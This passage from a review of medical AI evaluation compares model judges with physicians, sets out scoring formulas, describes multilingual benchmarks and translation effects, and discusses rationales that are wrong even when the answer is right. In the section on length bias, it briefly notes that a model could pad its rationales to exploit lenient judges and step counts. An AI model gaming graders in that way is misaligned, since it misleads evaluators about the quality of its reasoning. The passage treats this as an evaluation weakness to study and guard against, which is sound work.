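| Gives all four steps, then adds that a splint will heal the tendons without surgery | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | Dangerous |
| Swaps the two tendons and concludes that he has cut both | 3 | 0.25 | Unsound |
| "If he had cut only the deep tendon, he could still bend the middle joint. If he had cut only the superficial one, the deep tendon could still bend both. So he has cut both." | 3, and perhaps 1 and 2 | 0.25 to 0.75 | Sound |

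The third row is a clear success, because the swapped version gets only a quarter of the marks.

The formula counts only expert steps, so a false addition does not lower the score, as the second row shows. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo point to the same problem in ExpertLongBench, a benchmark of long expert writing tasks. Models covered more than two-thirds of its checklist items on average, but coverage was only weakly related to accuracy. Their review recommends scoring completeness and correctness separately.

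The fourth row shows the penalty for a valid argument that the reference doesn't contain. The argument is correct and arguably neater than the expert's, but it omits the small muscles and only implies what each tendon does. A strict judge would give it 0.25, the same score as the rationale with false anatomy. The MedThink-Bench study doesn't report how often this happens. The penalty is probably small when there is only one sensible argument, and larger for diagnoses that a doctor can reach either by a telling sign or by elimination. Experts could reduce it by listing several acceptable arguments and scoring each rationale against the one it follows best.

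All steps also count equally, so missing the fourth would lower the score as much as missing the third, although the third decides the answer. The weighting matters in practice. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo describe a study in which models met 80% to 90% of simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of those most important for safety.

### The best test-taker and the best explainer

On MedThink-Bench, the order of the models changes when the score is for reasoning.

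| Model | Answer accuracy | Reasoning score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 38.4% | 0.769 (1st of 12) |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | 49.0% | 0.737 (2nd) |
| OpenAI o3 | 69.2% (1st) | below 0.727 (not in the top three) |

MedGemma, which is much smaller than most commercial models, covered more than three-quarters of the experts' steps but got most of the answers wrong. The researchers say such mismatches can occur when a model reasons well through most of the steps and then makes a mistake, or when it reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning.

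In one example, a 62-year-old man develops a fever and a cough a week after being admitted to hospital for a stroke. Llama 3.3 identified a bacterial infection and then hospital-acquired pneumonia, the first two of three steps in the expert reasoning. It missed the third, that *Staphylococcus aureus* is the most common cause in such patients, and chose another bacterium. Its answer was wrong, and its reasoning score was 2/3.

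The formula may account for some of the gap. A long rationale has more chances to cover a step than a short one, and OpenAI doesn't release o3's full reasoning trace, so the judge could mark only the visible part. The experts also ranked MedGemma first, but if they used the same list, they would have favoured longer rationales in the same way. The measured accuracy could also be too low for some models, because software extracted answers using fixed text patterns and may have missed those in an unusual format. The result therefore shows that accuracy and coverage are different, but it is weaker evidence that MedGemma reasons better than o3.

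### How judges compare with physicians

The largest set of comparisons between model judges and physicians comes from Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*. They collected 9,217 scores that physicians had given to answers by clinicians and models in seven earlier studies. Model judges then scored the same answers with the same rubrics. The table shows how often the best of three leading models agreed with the physicians, and how often the physicians agreed with each other.

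| Task | Best judge | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients at a Boston hospital | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 88% |
| Teaching cases from *NEJM* Healer | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 77% |
| "Landmark" diagnostic cases | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 67% |
| Difficult published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 87% (GPT-5) | 92% |
| Decisions about treatment and further care | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 95% |

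On three tasks, the best judge did about as well as another physician. But the best judge varied by task, and a researcher without physicians' scores would not know which model to choose. On the landmark cases, Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5 agreed with them only 28% to 30% of the time. Claude was the harshest of the three on the difficult published cases and the most lenient on the emergency patients, so a fixed correction to its scores wouldn't help.

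Raw percentage agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. If physicians give most answers full marks, a judge that always gives full marks will agree with them most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. In an audit of 21 judge models cited by Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa.

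#### Criterion by criterion

Williams and colleagues compared five model judges with six clinicians on about 3,000 responses to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Models had written some of the responses, and other clinicians had written the rest. The judges and clinicians scored the responses from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria. The researchers called a judge equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if they could be 95% sure that its expected score was within 0.2 points of the clinicians' score.

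Claude Opus 4.1 passed this test on four criteria, MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and GPT-OSS on none. (The paper's discussion section lists only one for GPT-5.) A weighted combination of judges passed it on five. Gemini scored too leniently on eight criteria, and GPT-5 scored too harshly on eight. No judge passed the test on the criterion "potential for demographic bias", because nearly all of them gave every response a perfect score. The local clinicians saw possible bias in some responses, though they did not always agree on which.

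A second 2026 study, *Physicians and artificial intelligence diverge in evaluating large language models on real clinical cases* by Shi and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study compared more than 400 physicians with matched AI evaluators on real cases from several centres and found that the two groups' ratings differed substantially.

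Bokov and colleagues checked their judge in the same way before using it to grade second opinions on difficult cases. Six physicians scored a sample on a scale from 0 to 3, and software searched for the judge instructions that best reproduced the physicians' scores. On cases held back from this search, the judge's average error for factual accuracy fell from 1.22 points to 0.63, and for treatment plans from 0.89 to 0.50. For safety, it stayed at about one point.

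The judge's error was largest for the quality of the final conclusion, at 1.67 points. A judge that gave every report 1.5 would never be off by more than 1.5 points. The published error includes a penalty, which may cover cases where the judge gave no score, but even so the judge was of little use on this criterion. This was also the only criterion for which the judge could see the correct diagnosis, but a reference doesn't help much when a criterion combines clarity, evidence, agreement with the diagnosis and an appropriate degree of certainty.

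The judge was least like a physician when scoring conclusions, which undermines one of the benchmark's main findings. Bokov and colleagues conclude that models are good at reasoning but weak at turning it into a final conclusion, because 63% of the judge's scores for conclusions were 0 or 1.

### A judge's taste for its own style and for length

A model judge may rate text more highly when it resembles the model's own. Favouring similar phrasing is unfair but medically harmless, while shared errors are more serious. A model that has wrongly learned that the lumbrical muscles bend the middle joint will write this in a rationale and then approve it as a judge. On MMedBench, a GPT-4 judge might also favour any model trained on GPT-4's explanations.

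The evidence for self-preference is mixed:

- Buckley and colleagues looked for it in three leading models on four tasks and found no systematic effect.
- In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than judges from other model families did.
- GPT-OSS-120B, the judge in *AI Consilium*, also graded its own reports. It gave the treatment plan full marks in all 190 of its free-form reports, while the top-ranked model averaged 2.77 out of 3. But it marked its own reports below average on safety.

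The strongest case comes from *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). In it, 149 American physicians compared pairs of answers to questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a medical search tool. The answers came from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs without being told which system had written each answer.

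Physicians ranked GPT-5.5 last on all five criteria, but as a judge GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness. Its rankings had an average Kendall's tau of −0.20 with the physicians' rankings, compared with 0.27 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini. These figures are rough because, with only four systems to rank, swapping one adjacent pair changes tau by a third. The model judges generally agreed with the physicians on the winner, OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it, although it also won among those without accounts.

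The apparent self-preference could partly arise because the judge penalizes short answers less than physicians do. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and complete.

Williams and colleagues measured both biases. In the table below, a value of 1 means no effect, and a value of 2 for length means the odds of a higher rating double when a response is one standard deviation longer.

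| Rater | Effect of length | Effect of own kind |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 1.20 | 2.65 |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| MedGemma | 1.11 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 1.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.57 | not published |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 | 1.66 |

For a model, "own kind" means responses from the same family of models, and for clinicians, responses by other clinicians. The clinicians preferred their own kind by far the most strongly. They may have been biased, or the human responses may have suited Rwandan clinics better in ways that the judges could not recognize.

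All the judges except GPT-5 were too lenient about irrelevant content, though there was no such pattern for missing content. A longer response often deserves a higher mark because it can contain more of what matters, but a model could exploit this leniency by padding its rationales. Padding could also exploit a step check, because extra text can add steps to the count but never remove any.

### How good is the case for judges?

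People who defend model judges mainly argue that a detailed reference turns a hard medical judgement into a simple reading task, and that it is unfair to expect a model to match physicians perfectly when physicians disagree with each other.

#### A narrower task

MedThink-Bench supports the first argument, with the reservation about the shared list. HealthBench also supports it, since GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria tested, according to Williams and colleagues. They suspect that the rubric partly explains why their own results differed. In HealthBench, judges decide whether a response meets a case-specific requirement, such as naming a drug and its dose, while Williams and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 5 on general qualities. The two studies also used different questions, judges and statistics, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the rubric.

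*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested a judge on another narrow task, sorting an AI system's replies to patients' questions about surgery into set categories. The judge agreed closely with physicians, but the study describes it as a way to choose which replies a human should review, not as a replacement for that human.

Model judges' scores have also correlated well with physicians' scores on some wider tasks. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), a judge's scores for clinical notes correlated with physicians' scores at 0.66 to 0.86 on one dataset. But correlation ignores a constant difference. A judge that gave every note one point more than the physicians did would correlate perfectly with them and still pass notes that they would fail.

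#### Physicians disagree too

The second argument is also partly right, because a judge can't agree closely with clinicians who disagree with each other. In the Rwandan study, the average kappa was 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, so the judges agreed with the clinicians not much less than the clinicians agreed with each other. In the study by Feng and colleagues, kappa between physicians was 0.23 to 0.38 on four criteria and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify.

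However, averaging evens out physicians' disagreements better than it does a judge's errors. If one physician is strict and another lenient, adding more physicians brings the average closer to the group's view. Running the same judge again doesn't help because it mostly gives the same judgments (kappa between repeated runs was 0.90). Combining different judges helps only if they err in different ways. In the Rwandan study, combining judges raised the number of matched criteria from four to five, but in Feng and colleagues' study, the combined judges had a tau of −0.07 with the physicians.

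Training the judge on physicians' scores seems to work better. Buckley and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter open model on 2 to 46 scored cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose from 82% to 92% on the difficult published cases and from 46% to 61% on the landmark ones. On the emergency cases, raw agreement also rose, but kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60. Showing the same model five scored examples in its prompt gave inconsistent results and made it worse on one task. Fine-tuning suits a benchmark with a modest budget, since physicians need to score only a small sample.

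A model judge that scores answers exactly as physicians do will also reproduce the weaknesses of their rubric. When Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only about the first 40 words of difficult published cases, its ten suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 42% of them, though it ranked that diagnosis first in only 12%. On the landmark cases, a similarly short extract was enough to earn at least 80% of the marks, which were partly for the quality of the reasoning. The researchers suggest that such rubrics may reward good guesses.

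### What this means for a multilingual benchmark

Most of this evidence is in English. The cases that Buckley, Bokov and Feng used come from American hospitals, journals and doctors, and MedThink-Bench's published examples are in English. The exceptions are the Rwandan study, which also used Kinyarwanda, and the German benchmark.

A step check for MMedBench would also need new references. GPT-4's paragraphs don't separate the steps an answer needs from background information, and a program that simply split them into steps would turn any mistakes into required steps. Physicians would have to write or correct the lists of required steps in all six languages.

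## Do the judgements hold across languages?

Suppose a judge gives a model's explanations an average of 4.3 out of 5 in English and 3.4 in Swahili. The Swahili explanations may contain more medical errors or be badly written. The translation may also have changed the questions, or the judge may misread Swahili. Each cause needs a different remedy, and researchers can tell them apart only by changing one thing at a time.

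| Possible cause | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| A weaker model | Ask the same questions in both languages, with checked translations and an answer key instead of a judge |
| An altered question | Test the same model on the translation before and after experts correct it |
| A less reliable judge | Have physicians who read the language grade the same texts as the judge |

*HealMed*, the nine-language benchmark released in August 2026, includes a version of all three tests.

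### The same 1,000 items in nine languages

The researchers chose 1,000 English items from nine existing datasets: 300 multiple-choice exam questions, 400 open questions and 300 pairs of statements. For each pair, a model has to decide how the statements are related, for example whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. Software translated all the items into German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu.

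Two medical experts, fluent in English and the other language, then checked every translation. The first scored it and corrected it where necessary. The second independently scored the uncorrected translation, checked the corrections and fixed any remaining errors. In all, 23 physicians and other medical experts took part.

Fourteen models answered the multiple-choice questions and the statement pairs. On average, they did worse in every other language than in English.

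| Language | Average loss compared with English |
|---|---|
| German, Spanish, Portuguese | 2.1 to 3.8 points |
| Thai | 5.9 points |
| Japanese | 6.1 points |
| Chinese | 6.5 points |
| Swahili | 15.4 points |
| Zulu | 28.9 points |

Swahili and Zulu are lower-resource languages, with little digital text and few labelled datasets for models to learn from. Losses in these languages differed widely between models, which the averages do not show. According to the published scores, the five proprietary models lost about 4 points in Swahili and 9 in Zulu, while the nine open-weight models lost about 22 and 40. Medical training did not close the gap. A good overall average does not guarantee a small gap either. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B both averaged about 65%, but Qwen scored 27 points lower in the lower-resource languages (here including Thai) than in the others, while Gemma scored only 10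 points lower.

Most of the gap must come from the models. These items were scored against an answer key, so an unreliable judge can't explain the losses. Translation errors that two experts missed can't explain much of a 40-point loss either, because other models lost only 9 points on the same text.

A lack of medical knowledge does not fully explain the poor results. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B got one of 75 Spanish exam questions right when they were asked in Zulu. Guessing would have got about 15 right. A score that low suggests that the model often failed to return a valid option letter. The instructions were also in Zulu, so a model could fail by misunderstanding them rather than the medical question.

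The models were also instructed to give only a letter, which may exaggerate the effect of language. *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering* (Molavi, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 9,733 questions in both languages. Small models that answered directly lost up to 12.4 points in Swedish, but no model lost more than 2.7 when it reasoned first. For the six models tested both ways, reasoning cut the average loss from 6.2 points to 1.7.

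Reasoning helps less in languages that a model handles very poorly. *HealMed* tested only one model, Qwen3-32B, both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the model's loss in Swahili fell from about 30 points to 16, but its loss in Zulu stayed at about 50. A benchmark that requires a rationale before the answer may show a smaller gap than one that requires only a letter, at least in languages the model can handle.

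### What happens when experts correct the translation?

The *HealMed* team kept the uncorrected translations and ran the models on both versions. To allow for random variation between runs, they subtracted the change in English, where the text was the same each time:

adjusted shift = change in the translated language − change in English

Corrections raised accuracy for some language-dataset pairs and lowered it for others. The average absolute change was 5.8 points in Zulu, 4.9 in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and less in the other languages.

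Making a question clearer should raise scores, but a correction might lower them, partly because good medical language isn't always easiest for models. The Thai clinician whom the team consulted said that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation, so doctors use the English ones. The Japanese clinician generally preferred Japanese terms, except for things such as scans and laboratory tests. An edit can therefore bring a question closer to local usage without correcting any error, and the new wording may be easier or harder for a model.

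Some of the shift is probably chance. The experts changed only about 1% of the words in Zulu. One word can reverse a question's meaning, but each multiple-choice dataset has only 75 questions, and the models' settings allowed some randomness. If a model guessed at random among four options, its score would differ by an average of 5.6 points between two runs on identical text. The evidence from Thai is stronger, because experts changed 9% of the words and the average score of all 14 models moved by 6.9 points on one dataset.

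On the open questions, scores were lower after correction in 18 of 24 combinations, but never by more than 0.15 points on a five-point scale. A model judge graded these answers, and the researchers suspect it was better suited to the literal wording of machine translation. If so, on a benchmark with machine-translated references, rationales that read like translations could score higher than ones that read like a local doctor's notes.

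Translations still need checking, even with better software. Molavi and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to translate their questions into Swedish, then had three other models look for errors using Swedish medical dictionaries and registers. The checks led to corrections in 1,063 of 10,363 translations, while another 624 had a confirmed error but no accepted correction. They excluded these unresolved items in both languages to keep the comparison fair.

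### Was the judge wrong about the Japanese answers?

The open questions in *HealMed* are only indirectly relevant to rationales. Models answered questions such as "What is the pathophysiology of asthma?" rather than justifying a choice between options, and the prompt included an instruction to leave out explanations. But the judging was similar to judging rationales, because GPT-5.5 compared medical prose with a reference and scored it from 1 to 5 on completeness, agreement with the reference, clinical consensus, appropriateness and safety.

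Scores fell by an average of 0.94 points in Swahili and 1.26 in Zulu. The judge flagged problems with medical terminology in half of the Swahili answers and 64% of the Zulu ones. Medical experts graded 45 answers in each of three languages (three models answering 15 questions) to check whether such judgements can be trusted.

| Language | Experts' average | Judge's average | Scores within one point | Concordance |
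|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6% | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9% | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4% | 0.11 |

Concordance is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike correlation, it falls when one grader is consistently harsher. The usual formula is:

concordance = 2 × covariance / (variance of experts' scores + variance of judge's scores + (difference in averages)²)

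The Japanese figure looks so poor partly because the experts' scores are close to the maximum of 5. When nearly every answer gets 4 or 5, there is little variation for the judge to match. Suppose the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the judge's scores have one of 0.7, and the two correlate at 0.5. With the actual difference in averages (0.76 points before rounding), concordance would be 0.18. If the experts' scores varied as much as the judge's, it would be 0.31.

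The ceiling can't explain the 0.76-point difference. The judge gave lower scores than the Japanese experts on all five criteria, and the largest difference, 1.04 points, was on agreement with the reference. In one published example, a model listed the advantages and disadvantages of modern DNA sequencing in general terms. The expert gave the answer 4.6, while the judge gave it 3.8 because the answer did not compare specific technologies. Both rated the answer as broadly correct but differed on how much detail it needed.

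The judge's average scores were nearly the same in all three languages, while the experts' ranged from 3.84 to 4.68. It isn't clear whose scores were less accurate. The Japanese answers may have been better without the judge's scores reflecting it, or the Japanese experts may have been more generous. A bilingual physician could help settle this by grading the same answers in two languages.

Small score differences between languages mean little here. The models' average scores in German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese were only 0.09 to 0.27 points below their English scores, and the judge and the experts differed by more than that in both Chinese and Japanese. The larger drops in Swahili and Zulu are harder to dismiss, especially because accuracy also fell. But no expert checked the judge in Swahili, Zulu or English, and English is the baseline for every comparison.

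### Does a judge give the same verdict in every language?

Researchers can also test a judge without physicians by giving it the same answer in several languages and checking whether its verdict changes. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, did this with five models on five non-medical tasks, covering 25 languages in all. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, treating each language as a rater. The average was about 0.3, and consistency was worst in lower-resource languages. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was a model trained specially for multilingual use.

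The kappa of 0.3 understates the judges' consistency. Fu and Liu showed them only correct answers, so a good judge should accept nearly everything, and kappa can be low despite high agreement when one verdict is so common. GPT-3.5 accepted about 98% of the answers on a reading task and got a kappa of 0.14. These two figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time. Llama 3.3 had a similar kappa on maths problems, 0.10, but accepted only 64% of the answers. Its verdicts matched about 59% of the time, barely more than the 54% expected by chance.

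Newer judges do much better. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) tested judges on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions in 23 languages. GPT-6.1 reached a kappa of 0.95, and Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.63. Jev, a much cheaper model that returns probabilities instead of text, reached 0.81.

In lower-resource languages, 10.5% of Jev's verdicts changed from right in English to wrong, mostly because it accepted wrong answers that it had rejected in English. A judge with this fault might catch the swapped tendons in an English rationale but miss them in Yoruba, and the benchmark would then understate the performance gap between the two languages.

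A judge can also be consistent across languages and still be wrong in all of them. When Liu and colleagues asked for ratings of response quality in 47 language varieties, the ratings from all three judges, including GPT-6.1, correlated with people's at only about 0.3. Marking a rationale is more like rating quality than like checking an answer, so the 0.95 for checking answers is not good evidence that a judge can score explanations from 1 to 5.

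Medical studies suggest that narrow questions travel better:

- *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini with trained annotators on 3,864 yes-or-no rubric items, half in English and half in Chinese. They disagreed on 76 items in English and 103 in Chinese, so agreement was about 96% and 95%.
- On open questions from Polish exams, Lasik and colleagues found a kappa of 0.65 between a DeepSeek judge and medical experts who decided whether answers were correct.
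- In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, pairs of physicians had an average kappa of 0.61 with each other on a similar task, and the best judges came close to that level.

All of these languages have plenty of digital text. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or lower-resource settings. Twenty-three compared the judge's decisions with people's decisions or with known correct labels in at least one language, two tested only the judge's consistency, and eight did neither. Fifteen of the 33 used judges from a single model family.

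Even the 23 papers that checked their judges did not always check every language they judged. One built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers without any check judged text in lower-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. The review recommends checking a judge on a sample in each language and reporting how well the human graders know the language and the subject. For a medical benchmark that includes Zulu, this requires physicians who speak Zulu, and the difficulty of finding them is one reason to use a model judge.

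### What if the model reasons in English?

A model may read a question in one language, reason in another and answer in the first. The *HealMed* team looked at 15 answers in each of three languages by HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model that writes a reasoning trace. All 15 Chinese answers had a visible trace, mainly in Chinese. Nine Japanese answers had one, and seven of those traces were mainly in Japanese. Seven Thai answers had one, always in English, even where the answer was in Thai. Molavi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B also reasoned in English when tested in Swedish, and wrote only its explanation in Swedish.

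*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of Japanese, reports that models can revert to English even when researchers try to make them reason in another language.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) translated Swahili and Telugu reasoning traces into English and gave them to a model answering in other languages. Accuracy was usually higher than with the original traces, although the content was meant to be the same, so the model apparently made better use of English text.

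*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English, but sometimes make errors in translating the question that they would probably have avoided by reasoning in the original language. For example, the Russian word "рука" can mean either "hand" or "arm", so a model could mistranslate a hand wound as an arm wound and then reason correctly about the wrong injury. It can also make an error when translating its conclusion back into Russian. A physician who reads only the final rationale can see the mistake but can't tell whether it came from the medical reasoning or the translation, which a developer would need to know to fix it.

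### Reasoning in two languages at once

Gao and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of both languages. Their system, Med-CoReasoner, rests on the idea that English gives a model a better logical structure, while the local language preserves knowledge of local terms and practice. It works in five steps:

1. The model translates the question into English and reasons about it separately in English and in the local language.
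2. It reduces each trace to a chain of short medical concepts, such as "cannot bend end joint" followed by "deep tendon cut".
3. Software uses the English chain as a backbone and inserts related concepts from the local one.
4. A search retrieves passages in both languages, mainly from the MSD Manuals, a medical reference work.
5. The model writes its final reasoning and answer in the local language, using the combined chain and the passages.

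The third step seems to work against the aim. The software adds a local concept only if its embedding has a similarity of more than 0.5 to an English one. The local trace should contribute local practices that have no close English counterpart, but this rule would exclude them, although they could still enter through the retrieved passages.

#### Results

Gao and colleagues tested the system on two translated sets of multiple-choice questions. They also built MultiMed-X, which has 150 statement pairs and 200 open questions that need a long answer in each of seven languages: Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Two bilingual experts revised each translation, except in Yoruba, where one did. GPT-4o scored the long answers, and an answer passed if it got at least 4 out of 5 for both overall quality and safety.

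| Test | GPT-5.1 alone | GPT-5.1 with Med-CoReasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU medical questions, eight languages | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| Global-MMLU medical questions, Swahili | 79.2% | 87.6% |
| MMLU-ProX health questions, eight languages | 71.4% | 77.4% |
| MMLU-ProX health questions, Swahili | 67.9% | 76.0% |
| MultiMed-X long answers passed, Japanese | 89.5% | 93.0% |
| MultiMed-X long answers passed, Zulu | 85.0% | 91.5% |
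| MultiMed-X long answers passed, Yoruba | 81.0% | 91.0% |

The gains are largest where the model started lowest, but the second language doesn't account for all of them. With GPT-4o as the underlying model, the system gained 4.0 points on the MMLU-ProX questions, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning with retrieved passages, apparently also with GPT-4o, gained 1.9. The underlying model also needs some proficiency in the language, as Qwen3-30B gained nothing in Swahili on Global-MMLU.

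The long-answer results depend on GPT-4o's scores, which Gao and colleagues don't compare with physicians' scores. GPT-4o rated fewer than half of its own Yoruba answers acceptable. A model may judge a language better than it writes it, but this needs to be checked. Completeness generally improved more than correctness, as expected if the retrieved passages made answers longer. Safety scores fell slightly in Chinese and Japanese.

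The researchers also removed one language at a time. Removing English hurt performance more on the difficult multiple-choice questions, while removing the local language hurt it more on the long answers. This fits their theory, but each removal also took away the passages in that language, so the loss could come from missing information rather than missing reasoning.

#### Is the reasoning itself better?

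Scores for answers don't show whether the explanations improved, so Gao and colleagues tested the explanations in two other ways. One was to train other models on the system's explanations, on the theory that models learn more from sound reasoning. On MMedBench, these models scored two to three points higher on average than models trained on GPT-4's rationales. But the test didn't compare them with models trained on explanations that the same model wrote by reasoning in English alone, so the gain is only weak evidence that a second language helps.

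In the other test, four physicians, native speakers of Spanish, Chinese, Korean and Japanese, each compared ten pairs of explanations by Med-CoReasoner and GPT-5.1 without knowing which system had written which. Both systems had answered every question correctly, so the physicians could not mistake a better answer for a better explanation.

| Criterion | Med-CoReasoner better | Tie | GPT-5.1 better |
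|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 21 | 9 | 10 |
| Medical soundness | 18 | 11 | 11 |
| Safety | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| Fit with local practice | 21 | 13 | 6 |

The results for safety and local fit are unlikely to be due to chance, but the result for soundness, 18 wins against 11, could easily be. The study therefore doesn't establish that reasoning in two languages makes explanations more accurate. The physicians may also have guessed which system wrote each explanation. One published Spanish explanation by Med-CoReasoner refers to "the context provided", which reveals that the model had retrieved passages to read. The review included none of the African languages, where the system's gains were largest.

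Its design is still worth copying. It compares rationales only when the answers are correct, whereas most comparisons mix the quality of the explanation with the accuracy of the answer, as the student rankings on MMedBench did. It also asks separately about local practice, which can reveal a fault that a grader in another country would miss.

### Translated questions or local exams?

All these comparisons between languages rely on parallel questions, which keep the medical content the same. MMedBench can't be used for such comparisons because its questions come from separate national exams, and collecting more such questions would not help. *OpenMedEval* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has 326,100 medical questions, but only 453 are in English, and the rest are in Chinese and come from different exams.

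Translated questions can carry over another country's guidelines and differ from how local doctors write. *HealMed* takes half of its multiple-choice questions from Spanish exams, but it started from English versions and translated those into the other languages. The Spanish items therefore seem to have been translated into English and back, although the originals exist. Running the models on the originals would be an easy way to measure the effect of translating twice.

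Testing models on both translated questions and questions written in the target language makes up for the weaknesses of each. Molavi and colleagues trained small models on translated questions with worked solutions, which raised the best model's accuracy on their Swedish test from 23.5% to 52.0%. Because this gain might show only that the model had got used to translated Swedish, they also tested their models on two sets of exam questions written in Swedish, where the best ones gained 28 to 44 points.

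Whether judgements of rationales hold across languages depends on the reference and the grader as well as the question. A translated reference carries the original author's errors and national guidelines into every language. It is still acceptable for testing whether a model explains the same fact as well in Thai as in English, if bilingual physicians grade both versions. The question, the reference and the grader should all come from Thailand if the test is meant to show whether a Thai patient could rely on the explanation.

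## How often does a right answer come with a wrong explanation?

Few studies have paid reviewers to read the rationales behind correct answers. Published rates of faulty rationales range from about 3% to more than 35%. Much of this spread comes from differences in the task, what reviewers counted as a fault, and how many reviewers read each rationale.

### Two ways to count

One useful number is the sound share, the proportion of correct answers that have a sound rationale. Another is the joint score, which credits a model for a question only if both the answer and the rationale are right.

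sound share = questions with a right answer and a sound rationale / questions with a right answer

joint score = questions with a right answer and a sound rationale / all questions

joint score = accuracy × sound share

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and physicians find the rationales sound for 65% of those correct answers. Its joint score is 0.90 × 0.65, or 58.5%. A second model answers only 80% correctly, but physicians find the rationales sound for 80% of those correct answers, so its joint score is higher, at 64%.

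A student who has already checked the answer against the key needs the sound share, which is the proportion of right answers that come with a sound explanation. Without a key, the answer could be wrong too, so the joint score is more useful because it counts how often the answer is right and the explanation is sound. Neither number measures whether the model relied on the reasons it gave. Checking that requires tests that change the question.

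Separate averages for answers and rationales are not enough to calculate the joint score. If a model has 90% accuracy and reviewers pass 70% of all its rationales, the joint score could be anywhere from 60% to 70%, depending on how many of the passing rationales belong to wrong answers.

The joint score also gives no partial credit. In the tendon question, a model scores zero if it swaps the two tendons and picks E, or if it describes the anatomy correctly and then picks D. Researchers who publish a joint score should therefore publish the accuracy and the sound share next to it.

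### Fifty correct answers in Chinese

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023) introduced 68,119 questions from the Chinese medical licensing exam and included an early check of models' explanations. Medical experts reviewed the explanations for a random sample of 50 questions that the models had answered correctly, and classified the faulty ones as irrelevant, repetitive or inaccurate.

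GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave accurate explanations in more than 45 of the 50 cases. ChatGLM, a much smaller model, made more errors, both before and after fine-tuning on CMExam.

One example question is about the cause of metabolic alkalosis, a condition in which the blood is too alkaline. The fine-tuned ChatGLM correctly chose low potassium, but its explanation was that low potassium lowers the pH of the fluid outside the cells. That would make the fluid more acidic, which is the opposite of alkalosis. The Chinese text also says that the other four options can cause metabolic acidosis, when the right term is respiratory acidosis. The English translation printed beside it has the right term, so a reviewer who read only the translation would miss this error.

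The experts' ranking is also the opposite of the ranking by similarity scores. The fine-tuned ChatGLM had a BLEU-1 score of 31.10 on the benchmark and GPT-4 only 0.17, largely because GPT-4's explanations were short.

Fifty cases are too few for a precise rate. Even if 46 of 50 explanations were accurate, the true share could be as low as about 81%. It is also unclear whether the experts used the same 50 questions for every model. If they did, the questions were probably easy, since the original ChatGLM must have answered them all correctly and it got only 26% of the exam right. Easy questions may also be easier to explain. Taken at face value, GPT-4's accuracy of 61.6% and a sound share of at least 92% imply that it gave both a right answer and a sound explanation on about 57% of questions or more.

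### Which step fails most often?

A larger review found many more faults, but it used questions with images. In *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, an online quiz for medical professionals. They prompted the model to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and reason step by step to an answer. The answer and the rationale therefore came from the same output, as a joint score requires.

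Nine physicians, one for each specialty, marked every section of the rationale as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They had the journal's official answers and explanations to work from.

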